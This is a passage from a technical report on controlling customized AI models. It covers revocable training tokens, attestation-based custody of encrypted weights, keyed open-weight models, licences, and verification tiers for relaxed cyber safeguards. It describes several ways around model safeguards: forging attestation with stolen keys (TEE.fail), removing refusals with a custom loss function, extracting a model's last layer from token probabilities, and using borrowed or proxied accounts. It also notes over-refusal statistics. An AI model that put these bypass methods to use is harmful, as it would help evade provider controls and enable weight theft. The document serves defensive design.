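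| Revocation list | Until every service has the new list | A service may miss an update |

Short lifetimes are common because they need no central check on each request. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a service receiving a standard Microsoft access token verifies the signature and reads the permissions from the token, without contacting the issuer. The default lifetime is an hour, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. If dismissals happen at random times, an hour-long token stays valid for an average of 30 minutes afterwards, and 60 at worst.

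Microsoft also offers a system that notifies services when something important changes, such as an administrator disabling an account. Notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, according to Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*. Because this system doesn't rely on tokens expiring, Microsoft lets them last up to 28 hours. That reduces interruptions, but a service that missed a notice could accept a revoked token for more than a day.

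Fly.io uses a revocation list. Over 98% of its token checks use results saved from earlier checks instead of querying the central database, so its services regularly fetch updates on revoked tokens and delete the saved results for them. A service that loses contact for too long deletes all its saved results and has to check every token centrally again. *Token Status List* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) proposes a common format for such lists. The format was awaiting publication as an internet standard in November 2026.

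Training jobs have a further problem. A machine may read the whole dataset in the first minute, after which blocking its access to storage achieves nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when permissions change during a long task, the system must interrupt the work, and warns of delegated programs that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. The training program should therefore check its token after every batch and stop if the token has expired. If a token lasts for time L and a batch takes time s, the longest delay is

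L + s

With five-minute tokens and 20-second batches, the job stops within 5 minutes and 20 seconds of the dismissal. The limit holds even if the training machine loses its connection, because the machine then can't renew the token.

### Combining roles and capabilities

Roles are better for decisions about people. Miller and colleagues grant that access lists appeal to administrators, who can list and reason about human users. A hospital administrator can look up who holds the training engineer role, but can't easily find every copy of a token, especially if holders can make narrower tokens without telling the issuer. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) favors keeping delegations in a central record that administrators can change while programs run. Separation of duty also needs a central record, because the rule depends on what the same person has done elsewhere.

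Hardy wrote that some systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained, and argued that capabilities must be the foundation. In a training service, a program whose token fails might fall back on its ordinary role, which would restore ambient authority. The provider can avoid this by using roles only to decide whether to issue a token, and accepting only tokens once the job is running.

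The service issues the token only if J ⊆ E, where J is the set of operations the job needs and E is the set that the intersection rule allows the engineer. At each renewal, it checks J against the current E. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar intersection to limit an AI agent to what everyone in its chain of delegation may do. For the hospital, the service must check for permission to "train on the notes". If it checked for permission to "read" the notes, it would refuse the job because the engineer can't read them.

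When the hospital dismisses the engineer, an administrator can remove that person's role without having to find the token, and the job stops when the next renewal fails. If the hospital still wants the model, another engineer can request a new token and continue from the last checkpoint.

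## Controlling weights that run on the customer's hardware

A provider can stop a training job on its own machines by refusing to renew the job's token, but it can't stop a customer from running a model downloaded without encryption. The customer can run the file without contacting the provider, and every copy works as well as the original. A contract may require the customer to delete the model on request, but the provider can't confirm that every copy is gone, and the customer's nightly backups may hold dozens of forgotten copies.

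Copies of an openly released model spread even faster, and deleting the original page would not affect them. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT firm noze, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published the 753 billion weights of its model GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, and that people had downloaded them 94,403 times by 2 September. Z.ai's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 quantized versions, which are compressed copies that need less memory.

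### Four ways to deliver a customized model

| Arrangement | What the customer holds | What the provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted adapter | Permission to query | All further use |
| Downloaded adapter | The adapter | Access to a secret base model, without which the adapter is useless; nothing if the base model is open |
| Encrypted weights on the customer's machine | A file that works only with a key | The key, if the machine's protection holds |
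| Open release | A usable copy | Nothing |

Some services don't let a model's owner give other people permission to run it without also letting them download it. This was true of WriftAI, a platform for publishing models, until its *Models can now be restricted* (2026) announced a setting that lets people run a model without being able to download it.

Customers have good reasons to want more than a hosted adapter. The hospital may not want patient notes to leave its building, or may fear that the provider will close the service. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, adds that open weights let an organization inspect and modify a model and avoid paying top prices for simple tasks. Encrypted weights are meant to let customers run the model on their own hardware while the provider keeps control of it.

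### How attestation works

Encryption protects stored weights, but Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference that the computation needs full access to them. The machine therefore has to decrypt the weights where its owner can't read them. A trusted execution environment is a part of the hardware built for this. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's main operating system never has. NVIDIA extends this protection to its graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the computation when a model runs, and encrypts data traveling between chips.

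Before sending a key, the provider needs evidence that the machine is really in this state. Attestation supplies it. The hardware computes a measurement m, which is a hash of the software it loaded. The provider sends a challenge n, a random number that it uses only once, and the program creates a new public key p for receiving secrets. The processor then signs all three with its attestation key k:

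q = Signₖ(m, n, p)

The provider checks the signature on the machine's report, using certificates that link the signing key to the manufacturer. It also checks that the software measurement in the report is on its approved list and that the report includes the number it just sent, so an old report fails. The provider then encrypts its reply with the public key in the report. Only the program that created that key can read the reply, so someone who forwards a report from another person's approved machine cannot. The GPU produces its own signed report.

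### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, turned this into a proposed open standard in September 2026. As Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports, OPAQUE contrasts it with existing products, which protect customers' data from whoever supplies or hosts the model. The Weight Custody Manifest protects the model from the customer. It works as follows:

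1. Preparation. The provider encrypts the weights and signs a manifest that identifies them, lists the approved software measurements and states what evidence the hardware must supply. The custodian, which runs the key-release service, signs it too.
2. Challenge. The program on the customer's machine asks the custodian's key broker for a single-use challenge.
3. Attestation. The processor signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the program's measurement and a new public key. The GPU adds its own evidence if the manifest requires it.
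4. Checks. The broker confirms that it already trusts this manifest, since a customer could otherwise write and sign a more generous one. It then checks the certificates, signatures, measurements and freshness, and whether anyone has revoked the hardware's credentials.
5. Release. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this running program can read it. A single mismatch means no key.
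6. Withdrawal. The program has to renew its authorization at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the program must stop answering queries and wipe the key.

The last step resembles the short-lived job token, except that the wiping happens on a machine the provider doesn't own. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE cautions that the sample code can't prove that a real system has erased the key from memory. Siddique also notes that an approved measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting weights, the customer can use it. The provider should therefore check for every way the program could reveal the weights, including detailed token probabilities, which would expose the model's last layer just as they did on OpenAI's servers.

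OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. However, the public demonstration only runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique tried it, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one.

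The public test suite has 91 cases in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), which cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the program runs, and the ancestry of derived models. All 91 passed, which is good evidence that the code implements its rules correctly. However, the tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, and none of them run on real hardware. A provider would still have to test the exact machine that a customer plans to use.

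### Physical attacks since 2025

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack that needed less than $1,000 of equipment. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. An attacker with these attestation keys can also defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads with no isolation.

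Anyone who has the attestation key k can sign any measurement m. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review, reports that the researchers forged evidence with nonsensical measurements and that it passed at Intel's highest trust level. The Weight Custody Manifest has no defence against this because its broker can't distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen key, and OPAQUE doesn't claim that it can.

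The chipmakers don't plan to fix this vulnerability to physical attack. Intel (2025) repeated that its protection doesn't cover such attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations for the same reason. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. Commercial services are therefore in effect joint products of a chipmaker and a cloud company, whose guards and locked doors provide the physical protection that the chips lack.

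Encrypting the weights doesn't reliably protect them when the machine is in the customer's own server room, because the customer has physical access to it. Encryption still helps against remote intruders and careless administrators, but it probably only makes theft slower and more expensive for a customer determined to steal the model. *Tessera* (2026) proposes chips for small devices that keep weights encrypted in shared memory, so anyone who captured the memory would get only ciphertext, but this doesn't help with the servers that customers own today. A better compromise is to put the machine in a third company's data centre, where the customer controls the data but neither the customer nor the provider can open the case.

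Encrypted custody therefore belongs in the same tier as a full download. If the protection fails once, the customer has an ordinary copy.

### Locking abilities inside released weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes tiered language models, which need no special hardware. Everyone downloads the same weights, which run in a public configuration by default. A secret key lists components to swap between layers, such as two attention heads. Swapping them produces a keyed configuration with additional abilities. The key moves about 5% of the weights without changing their values.

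Swapping parts of an ordinary model ruins it, so the developer has to prepare for the key from the start:

1. Pretraining. Both configurations learn from the same public text. The movable 5% of the weights learns only from the keyed configuration's errors, while the other 95% learns from both. This teaches the public configuration to rely on the weights that stay in place.
2. Private fine-tuning. The developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on restricted data, in their keyed positions, to reduce

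L = L_priv + βR

where L_priv is the keyed configuration's error on the restricted data, R measures how far the public configuration's predictions have drifted from what they were, and β sets how strongly training resists that drift. Training the keyed configuration at only one step in twenty adds about 5% to the computing cost of pretraining.

El Feghali and colleagues built models of 180 million and 650 million weights and tried three kinds of restricted material:

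| Restricted material | Keyed configuration | Public configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish text | Improved steadily | No improvement |
| Following instructions | Won over 85% of comparisons | Won about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | Recalled all | Recalled none |

To see whether further training could break the lock, they trained the public configuration on half of the biographies. It learned that half perfectly but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes. A model that had never seen any of the biographies performed the same. Applying a random 85% of the key also recovered almost nothing.

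This is encouraging for secret facts, since one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's, but it is weaker evidence about abilities. The attacks targeted only the biographies, and someone who wanted the public model to follow instructions could train it on examples of instructions, as with any open model. The lock might protect a licensed database, but a developer shouldn't count on it to keep a skill from people who have the data to teach it. El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security and acknowledge that their models are small and that private training leaves detectable traces in the weights.

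Like an unencrypted model, the key can be copied and passed on. For a model with 100 billion weights, it would take up about 266 kibibytes, small enough to email, and the developer can't change which key works on copies that people already have. A version with three keys also worked, but each tier includes everything in the tier below, so it can't suit both the hospital and the security firm.

### Licences and reviews of hosts

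Z.ai used timing and law instead. It wrote in the model card that GLM-5.3's ability to find and exploit security flaws "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards, and that it gave selected security partners access first. The delay gave defenders a short head start, after which anyone could download the model.

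The weights came with a new licence, and *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reproduces its main condition. A company that sells access to the model for querying or fine-tuning must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially if the company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers, within reason. According to noze, the condition exempts products with the model built in and services that only relay requests to another host.

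Reviewing hosts makes sense because a host can still check customers and refuse dangerous jobs after the developer has lost control of the weights. But revenue is a poor way to choose which hosts to review. A revenue threshold covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security departments and a lot to lose in court, and exempts small hosts that ask their customers no questions. Reviewing every host that offers fine-tuning to strangers would fit the risk better.

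Nothing technical enforces the condition either. The repository record for *GLM-5.3* shows that anyone can download the weights without approval, so to enforce the condition, Z.ai has to discover a breach and then sue the host. Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has no such condition, and by 2 September people had downloaded it more than four times as often.

The licence for the Chinese model Kimi K3 requires anyone who runs a service for querying or tuning the model to sign a commercial agreement, and the MiniMax M3 licence forbids certain uses. Google and Meta have moved to Apache 2.0, a less restrictive, standard open licence.

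### What a customer must protect before taking custody

RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system should be likely to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
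| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The level of security a customer needs depends on who would try to steal the weights. If a security firm with thirty employees held the provider's best model, it would face the same thieves as the provider, and they would naturally try the firm first.

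RAND also advised developers to keep their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Customer custody does the opposite. If n customers each have a probability p of losing the weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 customers and a 1% risk for each, that comes to about 40%.

For a closed model on a customer's premises, SL3 looks like the minimum, because it is the lowest level that covers insiders. Even an SL1 attacker could afford the equipment for the TEE.fail attack, though not carry it out without more skill, and a technician with a key to the server room already has the physical access it requires. Separation of duty should therefore apply to the server room as well as the software, so that nobody is alone with the machine.

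Limiting outgoing data also slows theft of the weights. At one byte per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes up about 750 gigabytes. If the machine can send out only 5 gigabytes a day, which is ample for text summaries, a remote thief would need 150 days to copy it. The provider shouldn't rely on this limit to stop the customer, who may be able to change the network.

An adapter for an open base model is a much easier case, because the provider has little to lose and the hospital mainly has to guard the file as carefully as the discharge notes. The security firm may not need to hold the weights, since its tier 4 grader works while they stay with the provider.

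## Verifying customers before granting a higher tier

A request for tier 4 looks much the same whether it comes from a security firm or from criminals who have registered a company with a similar name. Before granting it, the provider can check who the applicant is, which organization they act for, what they want the model for, how well they protect their accounts and how they have behaved in the past. Each check needs its own evidence, because passing one is little evidence of passing the others. For example, an applicant with a genuine passport may no longer work for the firm.

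| What the provider checks | Typical evidence | What the evidence fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport or driver's licence, compared with a live photo | Whether the person is honest, or works where they claim to |
| Affiliation | Business registration, an email address at the firm's domain, an entry in an industry registry | Whether the business is a front, or whether the applicant may act for it |
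| Purpose | Description of the task, contracts, professional certificates, past work | What the customer will do after approval |
| Account security | Hardware key, single sign-on, short-lived credentials | Whether the account's rightful owner will misuse it |
| Past conduct | Earlier use of the service, fraud records, published research | Anything about a newcomer, or how an old customer will use new permissions |

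The customer's purpose is the hardest thing for the provider to verify, even though it matters most. A stated purpose is still useful because the provider can compare it with the permissions requested. If the security firm says it wants to classify malware but asks to download the full model, the reviewer can ask why it needs the download.

Identity checks help mainly by making a ban harder to escape, since a criminal who loses one account needs another person's identity to open the next. They don't detect bad intentions.

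### Identity assurance levels

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) includes a scale for how thoroughly someone has proved who they are. The service first works out which unique person the applicant claims to be, then confirms that the documents are genuine and accurate, and finally that they belong to the applicant. The guidelines grade evidence as fair, strong or superior. A mobile phone account can count as fair and a driver's licence as strong. A passport with a chip can count as superior because its data carries the issuer's digital signature.

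| Level | Evidence | Setting | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of any strength | Online or in person | Automated mass sign-ups, invented people |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Online or in person, with stricter checks of ownership | Simple forgeries, stolen documents, basic trickery |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | In person or at a supervised kiosk, with a trained agent and a biometric sample | Advanced forgeries and trickery |

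IAL3 provides more confidence than IAL2 through the supervised session and a stored fingerprint or face image, which the service can use later to check that it is dealing with the same person. It requires no more documents than IAL2.

The scale covers only one row of the table of evidence. Temoshok and colleagues limit it to people, so it can't establish that a company is real. They also exclude the question of who is suitable for a service, so a criminal with a genuine passport can reach IAL3.

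A companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) defines a separate scale, authentication assurance levels (AALs), for logging in after enrolment. AAL2 requires two factors, such as a password and a device. AAL3 also requires a cryptographic key that resists phishing and can't leave its hardware, which rules out passkeys that sync between a person's devices. Stricter identity checks have to come with stricter login requirements. If the hospital's administrator proves their identity in person but then logs in with only a password, anyone who steals the password gains the administrator's access.

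### Matching evidence to tiers

The table below applies these checks to the five tiers set out earlier. Like the tiers, it is an illustration.

| Tier | Identity | Affiliation | Purpose | Account security | Past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompts and settings | None | Billing details | None | AAL1 | No current ban |
| 2. Guided tuning | IAL1 for the administrator | Business registration, if any | Short description | AAL2 | No current ban |
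| 3. Adjustable tuning | IAL2 for the administrator | Registration that the provider has looked up itself | A reason for each permission | AAL2 with a phishing-resistant login | No current ban |
| 4. Programmable training | IAL2 for everyone who can train | Same, plus confirmation from a company officer | Independent evidence of the work | AAL3 | Six months in tier 3, or outside references |
| 5. Custody of weights | IAL3 for everyone who can reach the weights | Same, plus a visit to the premises | Contract that names the use | AAL3, plus site security at SL3 | Clean record in tier 4, or a record of guarding similar secrets |

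The provider requires more evidence from customers at tiers where misuse could do more damage that it can't undo. At tier 3, the provider verifies the hospital's administrator, and the hospital vouches for its engineers by assigning them roles. At tier 4, one dishonest analyst could use a custom loss function to remove a model's refusals with no suspicious training data, so the provider should know who each analyst is.

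The last column allows outside references because a rule based only on past use of the service would exclude every new customer. A criminal could also satisfy such a rule by tuning harmless models for six months.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cybersecurity work, is the most detailed public example of a provider verifying customers before it relaxes safeguards. It governs refusals and access to models but doesn't grant permission to train them.

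Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) responded with two levels above Standard, the default:

- Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests to certain general models. OpenAI recommends it for malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, so it would suit the security firm.
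- Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security research, including finding new flaws and writing working exploits.

OpenAI compared the tiers on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests under Standard and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. The test probably understates how much Blue helps with everyday defence, because it used only advanced requests. But it shows that removing the outer filters has little effect when the model itself refuses, and that most of the increase came from training a separate model. OpenAI therefore does the customization itself and verifies the model's users, so no customer needs permission to train refusals away.

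Approval for a level doesn't cover every model. OpenAI lists these combinations:

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, with an exception for users in organizations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
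| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

Newer general models thus need Red where older ones accepted Blue. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, which may explain the stricter rule. OpenAI is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue, so the requirement can also fall. The requirement is the same base-model limit as M(b) in the intersection rule. Providers should likewise approve customers for a tier on named models, because a customer they trust with this year's model may be too risky to trust with next year's.

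Organizations can apply for either level. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an intake form, then a "Know Your Business" check through the identity company Persona, then a review by OpenAI of eligibility and suitability. Approval for Blue doesn't imply approval for Red. Customers reach the ordinary usage tiers by paying, but buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval for either level. Red also requires single sign-on, and access to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API normally works only from network addresses the customer has registered.

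Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. They also need a paid plan and an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

They also need a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential. Much like AAL3, OpenAI accepts only certified keys whose credential can't be copied to another device. The key must also supply signed information about its model when the user registers it. A passkey on a phone doesn't count. Someone who later turns off the account protection or removes their only key can lose access and have to repeat the identity check and apply again. Account security is therefore a continuing condition of access, whereas many schemes check it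 only once.

After approval, an owner of the organization still has to enable Daybreak for particular groups of staff or for a named project, and OpenAI doesn't allow it on the default project. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user signed in through ChatGPT also has to turn on a switch that is off by default. Programs specify the Daybreak level in a request setting. These steps follow the principle of fail-safe defaults and keep an analyst's routine work under standard safeguards.

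OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak, passing outsiders' requests through it, or building it into a product. A separate partner program covers work that serves other companies.

### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon divides its safeguards by subject. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) lets customers with an approved business use adjust four domains on two models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro. A repost of an AWS article, HKU SPACE's *Teaching models to forget*, explains what they cover:

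- Safety: dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances.
- Sensitive content: profanity, nudity and bullying.
- Fairness: bias and culture.
- Security: malware and malicious content.

Nobody can adjust the controls that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy. This arrangement fits least privilege well, because the security firm could ask for the security domain alone, and a hospital treating addiction could ask for the one that covers controlled substances. According to AWS's *Responsible use*, Amazon's guidelines for the first Nova models moderate content that facilitates drug misuse or cybercrime by default, so both customers might run into unwanted refusals. The announcement gives no criteria for approval and refers customers to their account manager to find out whether their business qualifies.

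Anthropic publishes far more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
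| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The tiers change only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved customer faces the same limits on biology as everyone else. Some requests stay forbidden at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Like Daybreak, the program doesn't cover training. It covered only the Opus and Sonnet models until Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced its expansion to the more capable Mythos.

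For Red Team access, a testing firm can qualify with one independent proof, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

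None of these proves good intentions. Only the registration has to be a year old, so a front company could register early and gather the rest shortly before applying, though it would still need two certified testers. Anthropic prefers links to public registries because a reviewer can check them without relying on the applicant. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

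The evidence on security is weaker because organizations only declare that they have controls such as background checks and company-managed devices. But the service itself enforces some of the rules. In Anthropic's developer console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings comply, and Red Team access requires the customer to turn off API keys. A provider should enforce whatever it can this way and use reviewers only for facts that software can't check.

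### How many honest customers a check refuses

Suppose 10,000 customers apply for tier 4 and 10 of them intend harm. A check catches 90% of the bad actors and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. If N is the number of applicants, B the number of bad actors, c the share of them that the check catches and f the share of honest applicants that it rejects, then

bad actors admitted = B(1 − c) = 10 × 0.1 = 1

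honest customers refused = (N − B)f = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The verification check works well by most standards, but fewer than 2% of the customers it refuses are bad actors, so a reviewer who assumes that a refused customer is a bad actor will nearly always be wrong.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the tier. The provider refuses about 56 honest customers for each bad actor it stops, so the check is worthwhile only if one bad actor would do more harm than 56 wrong refusals. That seems unlikely for tier 2, where the provider keeps the adapter and can delete it, but plausible for tier 5, where one thief could keep a copy of the model forever. Only the harm beyond what an open model already allows should count.

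Adding more checks soon becomes expensive. If an applicant has to pass five independent checks and each wrongly rejects 5% of honest people, the combined rate is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

or about 2,260 honest customers refused. This is a good reason not to demand tier 5's evidence from a hospital that wants tier 3.

Appeals recover most of the honest customers who were refused. Suppose all the refused customers appeal, and a second reviewer with fresh evidence judges 90% of them correctly. The reviewer restores about 450 of the 500 honest customers but also admits an average of 0.9 of the nine bad actors, which raises the expected number with access from 1 to 1.9. This takes about 509 reviews in total and adds about 500 honest customers for each additional bad actor, which seems worthwhile for tiers 2 to 4.

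Unlimited fresh attempts are riskier. If a bad actor has a 10% chance of being approved on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one approval is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten (1 − 0.9ⁿ for n attempts). Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, so ten attempts would take about nine weeks. The attempts aren't independent if reviewers can see the earlier ones, so the provider should keep a record of refused applications. It should tie each record to a verified identity, or the applicant can start again under another name.

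### Small firms and researchers abroad

Verification favours large, established organizations because they have registrations, certificates and staff to fill in the forms, which a talented student may lack. Both OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit individuals to their lowest special tier. Anthropic's separate route for smaller testing firms partly addresses this problem. So does OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which invites non-profits, critical infrastructure organizations and maintainers of open-source software to seek subsidised access but does not promise it.

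A provider could also make the permission less risky instead of demanding more evidence. A student who needs to write a loss function could do so on an older model, or on one no more dangerous than the best open models. The research could then go ahead, and the provider would risk little if it had misjudged the student.

Location can also limit access for researchers outside the US. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reported that the company was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. According to the investor Tunguz, a US export order requiring checks on foreign nationals took Anthropic's Fable offline outside the country for three weeks in the summer of 2026.

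An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment among its reasons for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the customer to hand over access. Compulsion is a concern even when the applicant is honest, because a government may be able to order a company to share its account. This risk depends on where the organization operates and who can give it orders, and a researcher's nationality is poor evidence of either. The risk also matters much less when the provider keeps the weights and can cut off the account, so a provider could refuse tier 5 in a country where compulsion is likely and still offer tier 3.

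### Discretion, appeals and privacy

Private companies make these decisions, and a refused customer has little recourse. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies, and meeting its published evidence requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI tells individuals that its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed access from the affected Blue accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of success.

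A provider can reasonably withhold some of its reasons for rejecting an applicant. Temoshok and colleagues advise services not to tell a rejected applicant which detail failed to match, since a thief could correct stolen data one field at a time. They also require a way to seek redress that applicants can easily find, and recommend trained referees for people who fail automated fraud checks. Their advice about secrecy concerns identity data and doesn't justify withholding other reasons for a rejection. For example, the provider can tell the security firm that it hasn't shown a need for a custom grader, because that information would be of almost no use to a forger.

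A provider should therefore publish the evidence it accepts for each tier and tell applicants which of the five checks they failed, but keep the details of its fraud tests private. Someone who didn't make the first decision should hear the appeal. Publishing the criteria helps criminals prepare, but the better criteria, such as a year of verifiable work, are hard to fake even for someone who has read them.

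Verifying customers also puts their privacy at risk. A service that collects passports and face images becomes a target for thieves, and an engineer may reasonably object to giving a face scan to a company their employer chose. Temoshok and colleagues limit the personal information collected to what the check needs. For each account, the provider must record the type and issuer of the evidence and the method used to verify it. For most purposes, it can keep that record and delete the images once the check is complete. It can also avoid collecting images from people whose identity it doesn't need to verify. The hospital's nurses, for example, use the finished model through the ward software, so the provider never has to know their names.

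### Borrowed and proxied accounts

A verified customer can still let someone else use the account, whether for money, out of friendship or because they were tricked. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of an attacker who poses as an employer and persuades a job seeker to submit identity documents. The documents and the face are genuine, so an automated check may pass, leaving the attacker in control of the account.

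A hardware key makes it harder to share a login remotely, and a list of approved network addresses makes a copied credential useless from any other address. Neither stops the rightful user from typing in someone else's requests. A firm can also set up a proxy, a program that forwards strangers' requests through its own account, so the provider sees only the firm's name.

Contracts ban the resale of access, but honest companies need some way to serve clients. Anthropic separates internal from external use and approves each external service individually. In a managed service, the firm's own staff run the model and review the finished work, which is all the client receives. In a constrained product, the client uses a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients write their own prompts. Such products would be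 hard to distinguish from a proxy.

Borrowed accounts are more dangerous when they can be used to train models. A stranger who borrows Daybreak access loses it when OpenAI closes the account, but one who borrows a tier 3 account for an afternoon can tune an adapter, download it and, if the base model is open, keep using it after the account is closed. The provider should therefore ask for the hardware key again when someone starts a training job or requests a download. It should also treat training for clients as external use. If the security firm wants to tune a model for a bank, the provider should verify the bank as well, because the bank will use the result.

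## Checking training data, jobs and finished models

A customer who passes every check on identity and purpose can still produce an unsafe model by accident, because ordinary tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Permission to train should therefore cover only making and testing a model. Deploying a finished model, which includes downloading it, should require separate permission for that specific model, based on its test results.

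Some services make it easy to skip the customer's own review of a finished model. In 2025 Microsoft added an option to its tuning form that deploys the model automatically. Microsoft still runs its own safety check first, but if the hospital used this option, the model would be available before the clinical reviewer had read any of its summaries.

A provider can put five gates between the upload and everyday use:

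| Gate | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen the data | Openly harmful examples | Harm that appears only after training; the effect of a custom loss function |
| 2. Enforce parameter limits | Settings outside the customer's grant | Damage done by permitted settings |
| 3. Evaluate each usable checkpoint | Weakened refusals, harmful answers to test questions | Behaviour that the test questions don't bring out |
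| 4. Approve deployment | Poor work, missing tests, the wrong audience | Rare failures that the reviewer doesn't come across |
| 5. Monitor use | Misuse and failures on real requests | Harm before the first alarm; anything done with a downloaded copy |

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft runs the first and third gates automatically on its more advanced OpenAI models. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two stages:

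1. Before training, a screen searches the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the error message names the categories.
2. After training, a program simulates conversations with the tuned model and measures how often the answers contain the same kinds of harm. Above a fixed rate, the customer can't deploy the model.

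The result is a verdict of deployable or not deployable, and Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails at either stage. The checks run in a private workspace in the customer's region and don't store the training data, which would matter to the hospital. In a related tool that tests customers' applications, Microsoft says one GPT-4o model generates the hostile side of the conversation and another labels the risk in each answer, from very low to high.

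Both checks were still in place in April 2026, when Microsoft repeated in its transparency note that customers can't change the thresholds and that the checks ignore any custom filters.

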